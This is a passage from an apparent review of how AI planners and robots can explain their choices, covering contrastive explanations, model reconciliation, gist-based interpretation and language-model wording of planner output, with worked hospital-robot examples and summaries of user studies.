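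Many other removals also close the gap. Of the 585 combinations the program tried on this small problem, 489 made the costs equal or nearly equal. The first of the eight it ranked as best removed the fact that food is in a truck. The refrigerated truck could then stay at the depot and keep the meat cold while the other truck delivered it. This meets the definition of a cause, but no customer would accept it as a reason. Spoilage was also among the eight, but the program had no basis for ranking it above the others.

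### Two measures of a good cause

The group's later papers score each removal on two measures. Let P be the cost of the planner's plan and Q the cost of the plan with the user's constraint, and let P′ and Q′ be the two costs after the removal. Then:

degree of convergence = 1 − |P′ − Q′| / |P − Q|

degree of perturbation = |P − P′| / P

Convergence measures how much of the gap the removal closes, and perturbation measures how much it changes the original plan's cost. Ideally, convergence is 1 and perturbation is 0, which means that the detail accounts for the whole gap and removing it leaves the original plan's cost unchanged. If the user's constraint makes the problem unsolvable, the program treats Q as a very large number.

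In an invented version of the bridge case, truck 1 takes 40 minutes over the bridge and truck 2 takes 60 minutes by the detour:

| Detail removed | Truck 1 | Truck 2 | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight limit on the bridge | 40 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| All driving time | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Roadworks on the detour | 40 | 55 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Safety check before leaving | 38 | 58 | 0 | 0.05 |
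| Queue at the bridge | 34 | 60 | −0.3 | 0.15 |

The weight limit gets a perfect score. Taking out all driving time also closes the gap, but perturbation shows that it does so only because it removes most of the job. The roadworks are part of the reason for the choice, and the safety check is not.

In the last row, clearing the queue widens the gap from 20 minutes to 26 because it helps only the truck that is light enough to use the bridge. This reveals a small flaw in the mathematics, since Krarup and colleagues assume that a removal can never widen the gap, which would keep convergence between 0 and 1. A program using the formula should discard any removal that scores below zero.

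The measures fit less well when the choice is a trade-off and no rule blocks the user's plan. If the program removed every obstacle from the hospital's short corridor, B's cost would fall from 23 to 13. The planner would then choose B with or without the nurse's constraint, so convergence is 1, but perturbation is 4/17, or about 0.24. Reducing the corridor's expected collisions only from 0.5 to 0.2 would do better, because B would then cost 17, the same as A, and perturbation would be 0.

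In a similar example from *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), a user asks why the planner chose an electric truck over a petrol one. Setting the petrol truck's emissions equal to the electric truck's gives a better explanation than removing the need to drive. For the nurse, the equivalent answer would be "I would have taken the short corridor if it had less than half as many collisions." She can judge whether that is realistic, which she couldn't do with the figures 17 and 23.

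### How people explain the same differences

A program could use these measures whether or not people explain plans this way. A companion study by Krarup, Coles and colleagues, *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), collected explanations from 20 people. Each participant read about four tasks: delivering food, photographing stars and planets from a satellite, building houses, and collecting samples with a rover. For each task, they saw the best plan and then answered two questions about why an added constraint made the plan worse or the task impossible. This gave 160 explanations of 7 to 88 words.

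The researchers worked out which details each explanation relied on, removed those details from a formal version of the task, and calculated the effect. They had six hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Explanations correspond to abstractions of the problem | 151 of 160 explanations (94%) |
| The abstractions close the gap completely | 159 of 265 abstractions (60%) |
| Those that close it don't perturb the original problem | 127 of 159 (80%) |
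| Each explanation uses a single abstraction | 71 of 151 explanations (47%) |
| Explanations come from the task, the question, the plans, and reasoning about them | 88% of the text |
| Explanations are causal, not merely descriptive | 123 of 160 explanations (77%) |

The researchers compared each result with a chance level of 50 per cent, except the fifth, for which they report no test. All the tested results except the fourth were significant at the 1 per cent level. Of the explanations that used more than one abstraction, 43 used two, 30 used three and 7 used more.

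The last result, that people gave causal answers about three times as often as descriptive ones, matters most for the view that an answer should name a cause. In the satellite task, one causal answer was that one instrument can take only one type of image, so the satellite has to use both. A descriptive answer to the same question was "More steps are involved." The instruction to "explain why" may have encouraged people to give causal answers.

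The 94 per cent for abstractions is less impressive because the researchers also extracted abstractions from descriptive answers. When someone wrote that the rover had to make an extra journey, for example, the researchers counted its duration as the removed detail. Almost any feature of a task that a person mentions can count as an abstraction this way, so the hypothesis was hard to refute.

Participants' answers were also often wrong or incomplete. Of the 265 abstractions, 48 had no effect on the gap. More than half of these came from one satellite question, where participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. The satellite could do this while doing something else, so it added no time.

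In the food delivery task, one question was why a large unrefrigerated truck couldn't do the job at all. The most common answer, given in 16 explanations, was that the truck exceeded a bridge's weight limit. That limit is only a partial cause, because without it the truck could deliver the meat before it spoiled but would still take longer than the refrigerated truck in the original plan. Removing the need for refrigeration, which 10 explanations mentioned, would eliminate the whole difference.

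Krarup and colleagues recommend that an automatic explanation account for the whole difference, leave the original plan's cost unchanged, be minimal, and draw on the task description and the plans. The advice to be minimal has the weakest support, since more than half of the explanations people wrote in the study used several details. It may still be good advice for a program, but justifying it would require evidence about how much listeners can take in, and the study measured only what people write.

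Krarup and colleagues built this advice into a faster search. It ignores the order in which the program removes details, and it stops adding removals to a set that already closes the gap. They concede that an explanation resembling one a person would give may still not satisfy people, and they plan to test this with users.

### When the user has a different picture of the task

A user may object to a plan because she is mistaken about the facts. For example, a nurse who doesn't know about the morning trolleys may think the short corridor has only 0.1 expected collisions, like the other routes. By her reckoning, B's total is 7 + 2 + 6 = 15, which is less than A's 17, so her objection is reasonable, and the agent needs to tell her about the trolleys.

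In 2017, Chakraborti and three co-authors proposed treating explanation as *model reconciliation*. The explainer works with two models of the task, the planner's and the user's, and an explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model. In the standard version, the explainer looks for the smallest set of corrections that makes the planner's plan the best one in the user's model too. The explainer doesn't need to correct any other false beliefs the nurse has, for instance about the pharmacy's opening hours, if they don't affect the choice.

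This version compares the plan with every possible alternative, so it may correct mistakes that have nothing to do with the one the user asked about. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *RADAR-X* (2022), therefore define a *minimally contrastive explanation*. It is the smallest set of corrections E for which

cost of p in (user's model + E) ≥ cost of the planner's best plan

for every plan p that the user had in mind. The corrections have to deal with her alternatives and no others. RADAR-X, their decision-support program, applies a narrower version that looks for corrections showing the user's alternative to be impossible. If the alternative is merely more expensive, the program reports the extra cost and lets the user insist on it.

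In the RADAR-X example, a fire chief is planning how to put out a small fire in Tempe, Arizona. The chief wants to send both small and big engines, post on social media and address the press. According to the planner's model, the chief can't send both kinds of engine. The press will also pick up the news from social media, so there is no separate address to give. The chief knows neither fact. RADAR-X tells the chief only about the press, because one correction is enough to show that the chief's plan won't work. The chief goes on believing that both kinds of engine can be sent until another question brings it up.

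RADAR-X also uses the foil as evidence of what the user wants. It can suggest the workable plan that keeps as much of the foil as possible. In the chief's case, that plan keeps two of the four actions. It can also show which actions conflict and prompt the chief to choose between them, or list the largest combinations that would work. The last two options take about 30 seconds in this example.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the explanations on 35 students, who first chose their own plan for a delivery task and then saw a different plan chosen by the program. The students lacked two facts about the task. Those who asked why the program had chosen its plan received both facts at once, and 42 per cent then accepted the plan. Those who asked why it hadn't chosen theirs received one fact and could ask for the other. Of those who asked for it, 83 per cent accepted the program's plan. The researchers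 suggest that information may be harder to take in when it is given all at once. But the groups were small, and which group students ended up in depended on what they chose to ask. Students may also have accepted the plan without understanding it.

A more basic limitation of model reconciliation is that the explainer needs to know what the user believes. RADAR-X assumes that the program has the user's model in advance or can start from an empty one. It also treats the planner's model as correct. If no trolleys run on Saturdays but the robot's model omits this, the robot will correct a nurse who was right. The replanning method of 2021 makes neither assumption, but it leaves the user to work out where the disagreement lies.

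Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) consider cases where the user has all the facts but can't draw the conclusions that the system can. The nurse might know every route, trolley and weight and still not see why A is best, because she hasn't done the arithmetic. A simpler version of the problem might help her.

### If the user has no alternative in mind

This approach seems to depend on users naming an alternative, and many don't. In the RADAR-X study, 32 students wanted an explanation, and all of them had just chosen a plan of their own. Only 12 asked about that plan, while the other 20 asked more generally why the program had suggested its plan.

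Valmeekam and colleagues reply that the students had no stake in the task, and that experts planning a real mission would be more likely to have strong expectations. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Krarup and colleagues describe how users' questions changed when engineers automated the drilling of wells. At first users mostly asked how the model worked. Once they understood and trusted it, they were more likely to ask about particular actions and alternatives. Krarup and colleagues also note that a user can explore without a complete plan in mind, by forbidding one action and looking at the result.

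Alternatives that the planner picks from its own trade-offs may serve a newcomer better. They also help a user who asks too narrow a question, such as a nurse who asks only about the short corridor and would otherwise never hear about C. A program could offer a list of these alternatives first and then take questions.

### The cost of each answer

Every new question requires a new search. Finding a second plan takes one more run of the planner, which may be quick, but finding the cause takes many more because the program has to solve both problems again after each removal. In the 2024 experiments, Krarup and colleagues needed between 20 seconds and almost three hours to find a first explanation. The best version of the 2026 search took 218 seconds on average, compared with 323 for a plain search with the same shortcuts. Most of that time goes into solving the planning problems, so choosing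 better what to remove can save only a limited amount of time.

A nurse won't wait four minutes in a corridor to learn why a robot turned left, but teams on the ground, who may spend hours planning a single day for a rover, could wait that long for a reason. In a hospital, the robot could compare its plan with the user's alternative immediately and explain the cause later, or the operators could work out answers to common questions overnight.

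### When a poor search makes the user's plan look bad

A more troubling problem arises when the planner does a worse job on the user's alternative than on its own plan, because the comparison then makes the alternative look worse than it is. Everything the program shows about the second plan may be true, but the planner missed a better version of the user's idea.

Borgo and colleagues give an example with two packages, two trucks and two drivers. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, and so asks the planner to load the second package into the truck that already holds the first. The result depends on how the program replans:

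- If it starts again from the beginning and only requires that loading action, the planner swaps the packages over and still uses both trucks. The user's real question goes unanswered.
- If it keeps the plan up to that action and replans the rest, one truck makes both deliveries. But in a version where one driver starts far away, the truck still waits for that driver to walk to the depot, although the other driver could do the job alone. The plan takes 186 units of time.
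- If it replans the parts before and after the action separately, the nearby driver leaves immediately and the plan takes 104.

A user who saw only the second result would conclude that keeping a truck in reserve was a terrible idea. Replanning both parts can also be wrong, because it can lose the context in which the user suggested the action.

The program can reduce the problem by putting at least as much effort into the user's alternative as into its own plan. Sarwar's *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025) takes this further for systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a car that accelerates and brakes. Like Krarup's tool, his web-based tool adds a constraint and replans, but it then keeps revising the planning problem to look for a better version of the user's alternative. It also works with two planners, so the user can compare their answers.

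The hardest case is when the planner finds no plan. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, so a failed search may mean that the task is impossible or only that the planner wasn't good enough. Sarwar proposes a separate analysis that tries to prove, within set bounds, that no plan exists, and uses model reconciliation to explain why a task is unsolvable. Without such a proof, a robot whose planner stopped after ten seconds should tell the nurse only that it found no route of the kind she wanted in that time, because one may still exist.

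## Giving the gist in terms people use for their own choices

On a third view of these explanations, the robot should give the gist of its choice in the terms people use for their own choices: what they wanted, what they believed and what mattered more to them. A nurse told only that the short corridor adds 0.4 expected collisions still has to judge whether that is a lot, and on this view the robot should make that judgment for her.

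The main argument for this view is that listeners reduce figures to a gist anyway, and without help they may get it wrong. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when readers could look up websites' credibility scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Sites that sometimes distorted the truth often scored above 50, so a reader might well conclude that they were mostly credible. "Possibly not credible" would have been a better message, though vaguer than a score. Readers usually don't know what is normal for a score, as its designers do. For example, a nurse can't tell whether 0.5 expected collisions is typical of a hospital corridor or alarming.

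Familiar terms also make it easier to challenge an explanation. If the robot says it believed the corridor was full of trolleys, the nurse can reply that they were moved an hour ago. She would need a lot of practice with the cost function before she could object to a collision score of 10. Krarup and colleagues found that people tend to give causes when they explain plans themselves.

### Exact details and bottom lines

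The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory to explain how people remember information and use it in decisions. According to the theory, someone who reads "0.5 expected collisions" stores both a *verbatim* representation, which is the figure itself, and a *gist*, such as "it will probably hit something". People form the two in parallel and don't work out the gist from the stored figure, so they can remember a number perfectly and still not understand what it means.

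When they decide, people prefer the least precise representation that still separates the options. The simplest gists are categorical, and the most basic of these is the difference between some and none. If both options fall into the same category, people move to an ordinal gist, such as more or less, and then to exact amounts. The hospital robot's routes would look like this at each level:

| Level | A against B | A against C |
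|---|---|---|
| Some or none | No difference: both have some collisions and enter some private areas | A enters a private area, C enters none |
| More or less | A is slower, safer and more private | A is quicker and less private |
| Exact amounts | 5 minutes more, 0.4 fewer collisions, 1 fewer private area | 6 minutes less, 1 more private area |

The robot's choice of A over C is hard to explain by its gist, because at the simplest level the only difference between the two routes favours C. If the theory is right, a nurse who hears that comparison may well prefer C, even though the planner rates A three points better.

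Much of the evidence that zero has this special influence comes from problems about risk. In the best-known one, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other is a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain programme, but when researchers describe the same outcomes as deaths, most choose the gamble. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* sums up the fuzzy-trace account of this framing effect. Saving some people is better than perhaps saving none, so the first wording favours certainty. In the second wording, some people will certainly die under one programme and perhaps none will die under the other, so the gamble looks better. The theory predicts that the effect will vanish if the description of the gamble leaves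 out the zero outcome, and grow if it mentions only that outcome. These tests have a weakness, since people may guess what an incomplete description leaves out.

In *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (2018), Reyna applies the same idea to a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Adding the same outcome to both options changes which one people prefer, although it shouldn't under the standard theory of rational choice. Reyna's explanation is that the addition can change whether only one option includes a chance of getting nothing.

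Something similar could happen in the hospital if the managers decided that the entrance to the ward is itself a private area. Every route would then cross one more private area, so every total would rise by 3 and the planner would still choose A by the same margins. But C would no longer avoid private areas altogether, so a nurse who decides by gist might lose her reason for preferring it.

*A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions* describes gist in fuzzy-trace theory as the integrated meaning of the information, and explicitly not as a mental shortcut. Experts rely on gist more than novices do. For example, a student who sees that a classifier has a precision of 1.000, the highest possible score, may conclude that it is the best available, while an experienced modeller is more likely to think the score is too good to be true and look for a fault.

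### The mechanism and the meaning

That example comes from Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Broniatowski uses fuzzy-trace theory to separate explanation from interpretation, which computer scientists often treat as the same thing. An *explanation*, in his narrow sense, describes the mechanism that produced an output. An *interpretation* relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values, so that the user can make a decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's computer detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

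The two also suit different people. If an algorithm recommends rejecting someone who wants to rent a flat, an engineer can use the model's coefficients and the threshold the applicant failed to reach. The applicant is better off knowing that the problem was a lack of rental history, because they can fix that.

For route A against route B, an explanation in Broniatowski's sense would go like this:

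> I add the minutes, 20 times the expected number of collisions, and 3 times the number of private areas, then take the route with the lowest total. The long corridor scores 12 + 2 + 3 = 17, and the short corridor scores 7 + 10 + 6 = 23.

An interpretation of the same choice might be:

> The short corridor is full of trolleys, so I would often hit something there. The long way takes a few more minutes, but I put safety ahead of saving time.

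An engineer could check the first version line by line. The second is more useful to a nurse in a hurry, but it contains three judgements that the first leaves to her: that one collision every two trips counts as "often", that five minutes is "a few", and that the private areas aren't worth mentioning. Sukkerd and colleagues' template falls between the two, since it gives exact amounts but ends with a verdict. Broniatowski mentions a worry that contrastive explanations in general often lack context and so encourage people to rely on bare details.

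His medical example shows the opposite danger, that a gist can include good reasons the model didn't use. A model estimates from a patient's symptoms that there is a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a bacterial infection, and it recommends against antibiotics. Broniatowski's suggested interpretation is that antibiotics almost certainly wouldn't help, could have unpleasant side effects and could harm other people if doctors use them unnecessarily. A doctor would accept all of these reasons, but the model only estimates the chance of infection and doesn't consider side effects or harm to others. The interpretation is therefore plausible but only partly faithful to why the model made its recommendation. Broniatowski also quotes US credit regulations, which require lenders to describe accurately the "factors actually considered", and this interpretation would have trouble meeting that standard. The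 problem is easier to avoid with a planner. The robot's gist mentions only collisions and minutes, which are both in its cost function.

### Testing the gist on 205 people

Gleaves and Broniatowski tested whether a gist improves people's judgements. They used Information Tracer, a tool that tracks how a link spreads on social media, to help users spot coordinated misinformation campaigns. Its reports include how many platforms the link has reached, how many tweets the average sharer has posted about it, and what proportion of the tweets come from the most active 10 per cent of accounts.

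The participants were Mechanical Turk workers. Of the 240 who completed the survey, 205 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check or didn't finish the tutorial. Everyone read how the tool calculates each figure. A randomly chosen group also read a section called "The Bottom Line", which explained what the figures meant for the decision. For example, it explained that a high score for reach might indicate a campaign, because a link on more platforms can manipulate more people. It also stated that most links score 1 or lower.

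Each participant then used the tool on one of three links and rated, from −3 to +3, how strongly they agreed that it was part of a coordinated campaign. All three links led to misinformation about Covid-19, so participants couldn't tell from the content alone whether a link was part of a campaign. One link was above average on every figure, another was average or below on every figure, and the third was well above average on a single figure.

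The bottom-line section widened the gap between the ratings for the uncoordinated link and those for the other two (p = 0.03). The effect was small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation left over by the other factors in the analysis. It remained when the researchers controlled for whether participants had read the figures correctly, their mathematical ability and their work experience. The section had no overall effect on ratings (p = 0.55), as one would hope, since it should raise the ratings of coordinated links and lower those of uncoordinated ones.

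People who had read the bottom line were more likely to call the ambiguous link part of a campaign, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the clearly coordinated link. Gleaves and Broniatowski interpret this as participants distinguishing between some and none, which puts "possibly" in the same category as "definitely". That would be sensible for someone deciding whether to look more closely at a link, but the lost distinction could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to delete it. A robot that described routes with 0.2 and 0.5 expected collisions as "risky" would lose a similar distinction, even though that difference can determine whether it chooses A or B.

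The experiment supports the claim that a gist improves judgements, but it leaves open whether a gist makes a system feel easier to understand. Participants rated statements such as "The system's results make sense to me". Those who agreed more strongly were better at telling the links apart, and they also tended to be better at mathematics and more confident about it. These are correlations, and Gleaves and Broniatowski don't report whether the bottom-line section itself raised the ratings.

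*The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) hypothesized that people represent a system's meaning and its workings separately. The 2024 results partly fit this hypothesis. Ability and confidence in mathematics predicted whether people could make sense of the tool's results, but the analysis found no such link with whether they could explain how the tool produced them. However, the two sets of ratings were correlated.

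The comparison is also a flawed test of gist. The group without the bottom-line section got no guidance on how to judge a link from its figures, so the group with the section had extra information as well as different wording. The group with the section may also have spent longer reading, which the researchers couldn't measure.

*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) comes closer to testing the style alone. Its participants chose between two options, such as two apartments, by uncovering facts one at a time and taking notes. An assistant built on a language model then summarised the notes, either as a gist or in detail. In a preliminary study with 54 people, participants with the assistant chose more accurately than those without it, particularly when important and unimportant facts came in random order. Accuracy did not differ significantly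 between the gist and the detailed summaries. When the most important facts came late, 32 per cent of the gist group stopped searching at about the right point, while 80 per cent of the detail group searched for too long. A gist may therefore save people effort without improving their choices, but with 22 and 15 people in the groups, the difference in searching could easily be chance.

### Beliefs, desires and valuings

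*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) starts from research that found people explain their own actions with three kinds of reason: desires (what they wanted to achieve), beliefs (what they took to be true), and valuings (which things they preferred to others). These are close to the parts of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a type of program that chooses actions based on its goals and its information about the world.

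The designer of such an agent writes its options as a tree. In Winikoff's example, the goal at the top is to get coffee, and there are three branches below it:

- **The kitchen** has free coffee of low quality. The agent needs a staff card, which can be its own or a colleague's.
- **Ann's office** has free coffee of decent quality, but Ann has to be in.
- **The shop** has good coffee, but it is expensive.

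The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. A user asks why it fetched its own card. To answer, the program works its way through the tree. It collects the goals above the action, the conditions that made the action possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and a preference for each option that was available but not chosen. This gives six reasons:

1. It wanted kitchen coffee (desire).
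2. It had its own card (belief).
3. A staff card was available (belief).
4. Ann was not in her office (belief).
5. It preferred its own card to a colleague's (valuing).
6. It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee (valuing).

If the user instead asks why the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the program uses this foil to select the relevant reasons. It finds the lowest point in the tree where the routes to the two cards separate and drops the reasons from higher up. Either card would have led to kitchen coffee, so the reasons involving Ann and the shop are dropped. This leaves only the second and fifth reasons, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

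The filter removes less when the agent's choice and the foil separate nearer the top of the tree. If the user asks why the agent fetched its card rather than going to the shop, the two options separate at the top, so Winikoff's rules keep all six reasons. One of them is Ann's absence, which explains why the agent didn't use her office but has no bearing on the shop. When the user doesn't name a foil, the program keeps every reason it would give for at least one possible foil, so the answer can again be long.

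Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about 10 reasons, the typical length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same as the full one grew.

For the hospital robot, the explanation for choosing A over B would cite a belief that trolleys block the short corridor and a valuing that ranks the long corridor above the short one. The valuing is the less informative of the two. For example, "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" doesn't reveal whether the agent was saving money or time. Winikoff notes that designers can add each option's effects on the agent's values, which gives a more precise reason.

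### Do people want these reasons?

Winikoff showed people two systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a drone for search and rescue, each in three situations. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations and a third received none. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after dropping 30 for failed attention checks and 27 because the person's answers to different questions about trust were inconsistent.

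At the end, all the participants compared the two kinds of explanation for each situation. They preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suspects that the program sometimes chose the wrong foil. In one of the pancake situations, it explained why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it. A person wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment needed to know that the pancake was ready, but the filter had removed that fact.

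People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones. Their median rating was half a point higher for each system on a five-point scale. They also rated their own understanding more highly in one of the six situations, but one such result in six tests could be luck. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the explanations or the level of detail.

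Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the situations, people given the full explanation were significantly less sure that the system had done the right thing than people told nothing. Winikoff guesses that long or complicated explanations put people off. Both systems were behaving sensibly, so more trust was appropriate, but the study can't show whether such explanations would help people notice a bad plan.

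### Two drones over the mountains

The explanations in these studies concern single actions or figures. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes COGLE, a system that explains how two whole plans differ. Two AI-controlled drones each plan a flight through a simulated mountain landscape to deliver supplies to people in the field, and the user must decide which drone is better for the mission. The risks depend on the terrain, the flight path and the aims of the mission.

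COGLE gives three kinds of explanation:

- **"What" explanations** are short narratives that compare what each drone does on the mission.
- **"Why" explanations** are narratives that trace the difference to what each drone is competent to do.
- **"Where" explanations** are maps that highlight risks along the flight paths, including obstacles that the user may have overlooked.

The "why" explanations are the most unusual. The team determined each drone's competence through experiments with counterfactuals, which are situations altered to see what difference the change makes. An invented example of the resulting explanation is "the first drone can fly low between peaks and the second can't". People give reasons like this when they choose between two colleagues for a job. Because these reasons don't require a cost function, the method could also be useful for robots with learned policies.

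The user study tested whether the explanations taught people to judge the drones for themselves. Participants saw the explanations after they had made a decision. The explanations had a small effect on their ability to identify the better drone, and participants didn't learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

Looking back, Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations would help more before the decision, while the user is still comparing the plans. This makes sense for problems with many interacting parts, because the reason one drone was better on the last mission may not apply to the next, where the terrain and aims are different. In the study by Sukkerd and colleagues, people could see the explanation as they judged the plan, and the benefit was much larger. But they were judging the same plan that the explanation described, which is easier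 than applying a lesson to a new one, and COGLE's team hadn't compared the two timings directly. An explanation given before the decision also has more chance to sway it, for better or worse.

### One number, two gists

The most serious objection to giving people the gist is that a gist already contains a value judgement. "Only a few minutes" may be a fair description of a delay in delivering vitamins but a seriously misleading one if the delivery is adrenaline. Experts who agree on a number can still disagree about what it means. Given a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a bacterial infection, one doctor may call the benefit of antibiotics virtually nil and send the patient home. Another, whose patient is especially frail, may think it better to be safe than sorry and prescribe them.

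Broniatowski concludes that designers should tailor a system's output to different users, because people bring their own values to an interpretation. The slides *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, by Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, describe a planned study that could show how much this matters. Medical students and doctors will each decide about eight hypothetical patients. A control group will see no model, and the others will get one of two simple models that advise on antibiotics, along with a verbatim description of the model, its gist from a computer scientist's point of view, or its gist from a clinician's. The team had not yet piloted the study, but predicted that people who don't grasp the gist will defer to the model more, even when it is wrong.

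Tailoring also requires information about the user, and asking people about their expertise may not be enough. In Gleaves and Broniatowski's experiment, participants who claimed more experience with data science tended to be worse at mathematics and more confident in their mathematical ability. A system that gave exact figures to anyone who claimed expertise would often give them to people less able to use them.

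A better reply to the objection is that the figures aren't neutral either, because they depend on weights that somebody chose. A nurse who sees only the totals may never notice this. If the robot says "I put safety ahead of a few minutes," she can at least see the priority and disagree with it. The robot would be more accurate if it said whose priority this is: "The hospital has set me to avoid collisions even if it takes a few minutes longer." It could give the exact figures to anyone who asked.

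Designers can therefore vary the words for different listeners as long as they don't change the robot's reasons. Telling a nurse who worries about patients' privacy that the robot took the long corridor to avoid a private area would mislead her, even though it did avoid one and she would probably be pleased to hear it. The robot would have chosen A over B without that advantage. She would learn more about its priorities from hearing why it rejected C.

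## Having a language model write up a planner's reasons

A robot might give nurses a summary of its reasons and give engineers the figures behind the same decision. A language model can write a new explanation for each listener, whereas templates limit the robot to versions written in advance. To limit the risk of invented reasons, designers can have a planner make the decision and supply the facts, and use the language model only for the conversation.

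If a language model wrote up the planner's reasons, a nurse wouldn't have to find her question on a menu. She could ask whether the robot might have gone past the lifts, then how much longer that would have taken, and get an answer in ordinary English each time. The planner has already compared the routes, so the language model doesn't need to know the corridors or be good at arithmetic. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, divide the work this way partly because they doubt that language models can plan reliably on their own. Even if the models become excellent planners, a separate planner will still leave a record that someone can use to check the wording.

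The record only helps if somebody checks the explanation against it. Suppose it shows route A at 17 and route B at 23, and the language model writes, "I took the long corridor to avoid collisions and because the patients were asleep." The collisions are in the record, but the robot counts private areas and cannot detect who is asleep. A nurse would probably find both reasons equally convincing. The model could also misinterpret her question, or accurately repeat a record that was wrong.

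### Fluent sentences before language models

Programs could already turn plans into readable English without a language model. In *PlanVerb*, by Canal, Krivić and colleagues, designers add grammatical tags to a planning model. For an action that moves a robot between two places, the tags list the verbs "go", "travel" and "move", make the robot the subject, and mark the destination as a required part of the sentence. The program picks a verb at random, puts it in the right tense and fills in the names.

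PlanVerb also traces which actions make later ones possible. This lets it report that a robot called Tomo will travel to the kitchen counter "so Tomo can leave the paper" there. Users can choose how many of these links to include, which part of the plan to describe, and whether to merge several short moves into one journey.

In a survey, 42 people read two descriptions of the same plan for two office robots. One listed every step without reasons, and the other summarised the plan and gave reasons. With the summary, more than 80 per cent of people correctly answered questions about why an action was in the plan, compared with about half with the list. This is unsurprising because the summary nearly stated the answers. It also merged some steps, so the reasons may not explain the whole difference.

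PlanVerb explains what an action is for. For example, it explains that the robot took the paper to put it on a shelf later. It does not explain why one whole plan was better than another.

Upol Ehsan and colleagues took almost the opposite approach to wording in 2018 and 2019. They trained a system on what people said while playing a game, so that it would explain a move as a human player might. The rationales are designed to be plausible, and the researchers don't claim that they are faithful. Researchers who attach a language model to a planner are trying to get that fluency while keeping PlanVerb's connection to the plan.

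### Finding the facts that differ

A language model needs material to write up, but a complete description of two plans can be very long. ACXON, the algorithm that Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues use to compare robot plans, narrows down the material before any work on style begins.

ACXON stores what the robot knows as a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts that each connect two things by a named relation, such as "the tea plan has a cost". Suppose someone says "Can you bring me a drink?" and the robot finds two plans. Tea from the microwave takes 6 tasks and 27 seconds, at a cost of 27. Cola from the fridge takes 8 tasks and 59 seconds, at a cost of 59. ACXON collects the facts about either plan, deletes those that are the same for both, groups the rest by relation and joins them with words such as "while".

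The user can set three levels of detail, which correspond to how far the algorithm travels through the graph from the two plans. Each level keeps everything from the levels above it in the table:

| Level | What it adds | Tea compared with cola |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct comparisons of the plans | Bringing tea is a better and cheaper plan than bringing cola. |
| 2 | Each plan's qualities and tasks | The cola plan has a higher cost than the tea plan. The plans also include different tasks for handing over the drink. |
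| 3 | Facts about those qualities and tasks | The cola plan costs 59 and the tea plan 27. In the tea plan, the robot grasps the object just before it moves to the next place. |

The program's own sentences are stiffer, such as "'cola cost' has value '59', while 'tea cost' has value '27'". It can also be too literal about what counts as a difference. Both plans end with the robot handing over a drink, but the graph has separate entries for this, as task 5 in one plan and task 7 in the other, so the explanation includes both.

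A more serious limitation is that ACXON's rules classify a plan as "better" only if it beats the alternative on every quality, as tea does. If tea were cheaper but slower, neither plan would count as better, and the same is true of the hospital's routes A and B. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues suggest that users could write a different rule, perhaps one that weights the qualities.

To test the algorithm, they generated 30 pairs of plans from standard planning problems and compared ACXON with their earlier program, AXON, which had to describe each plan separately. They estimated how long the texts would take to hear, mostly by counting words and assuming a fast speaker:

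| Level | AXON | ACXON |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 2 | 171 seconds | 101 seconds |
| 3 | 783 seconds | 259 seconds |

ACXON's explanation takes longer at level 1 because it compares the plans, whereas AXON's only reports that both are plans. At level 3, ACXON cuts the time from 13 minutes to just over 4, which is still far too long for a conversation in a corridor. Some of the plans had more than 50 actions. The algorithm can shorten the text further by leaving out the tasks and reporting only qualities such as cost.

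The texts also required roughly a college reading level, according to a formula based on sentence length and unfamiliar words. AXON scored much better at level 3 because its very long text consisted of short sentences. Nobody read the explanations to find out whether they were useful. The two plans in each pair solved different problems, whereas real alternatives usually serve the same goal and would have more in common. Deleting shared facts might therefore save more in practice than it did in the test.

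### Rewriting the facts in plain English

ACXON's output is accurate but nearly unreadable, so it is a good candidate for rewriting. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) gave this output to a language model small enough to run on a single graphics card.

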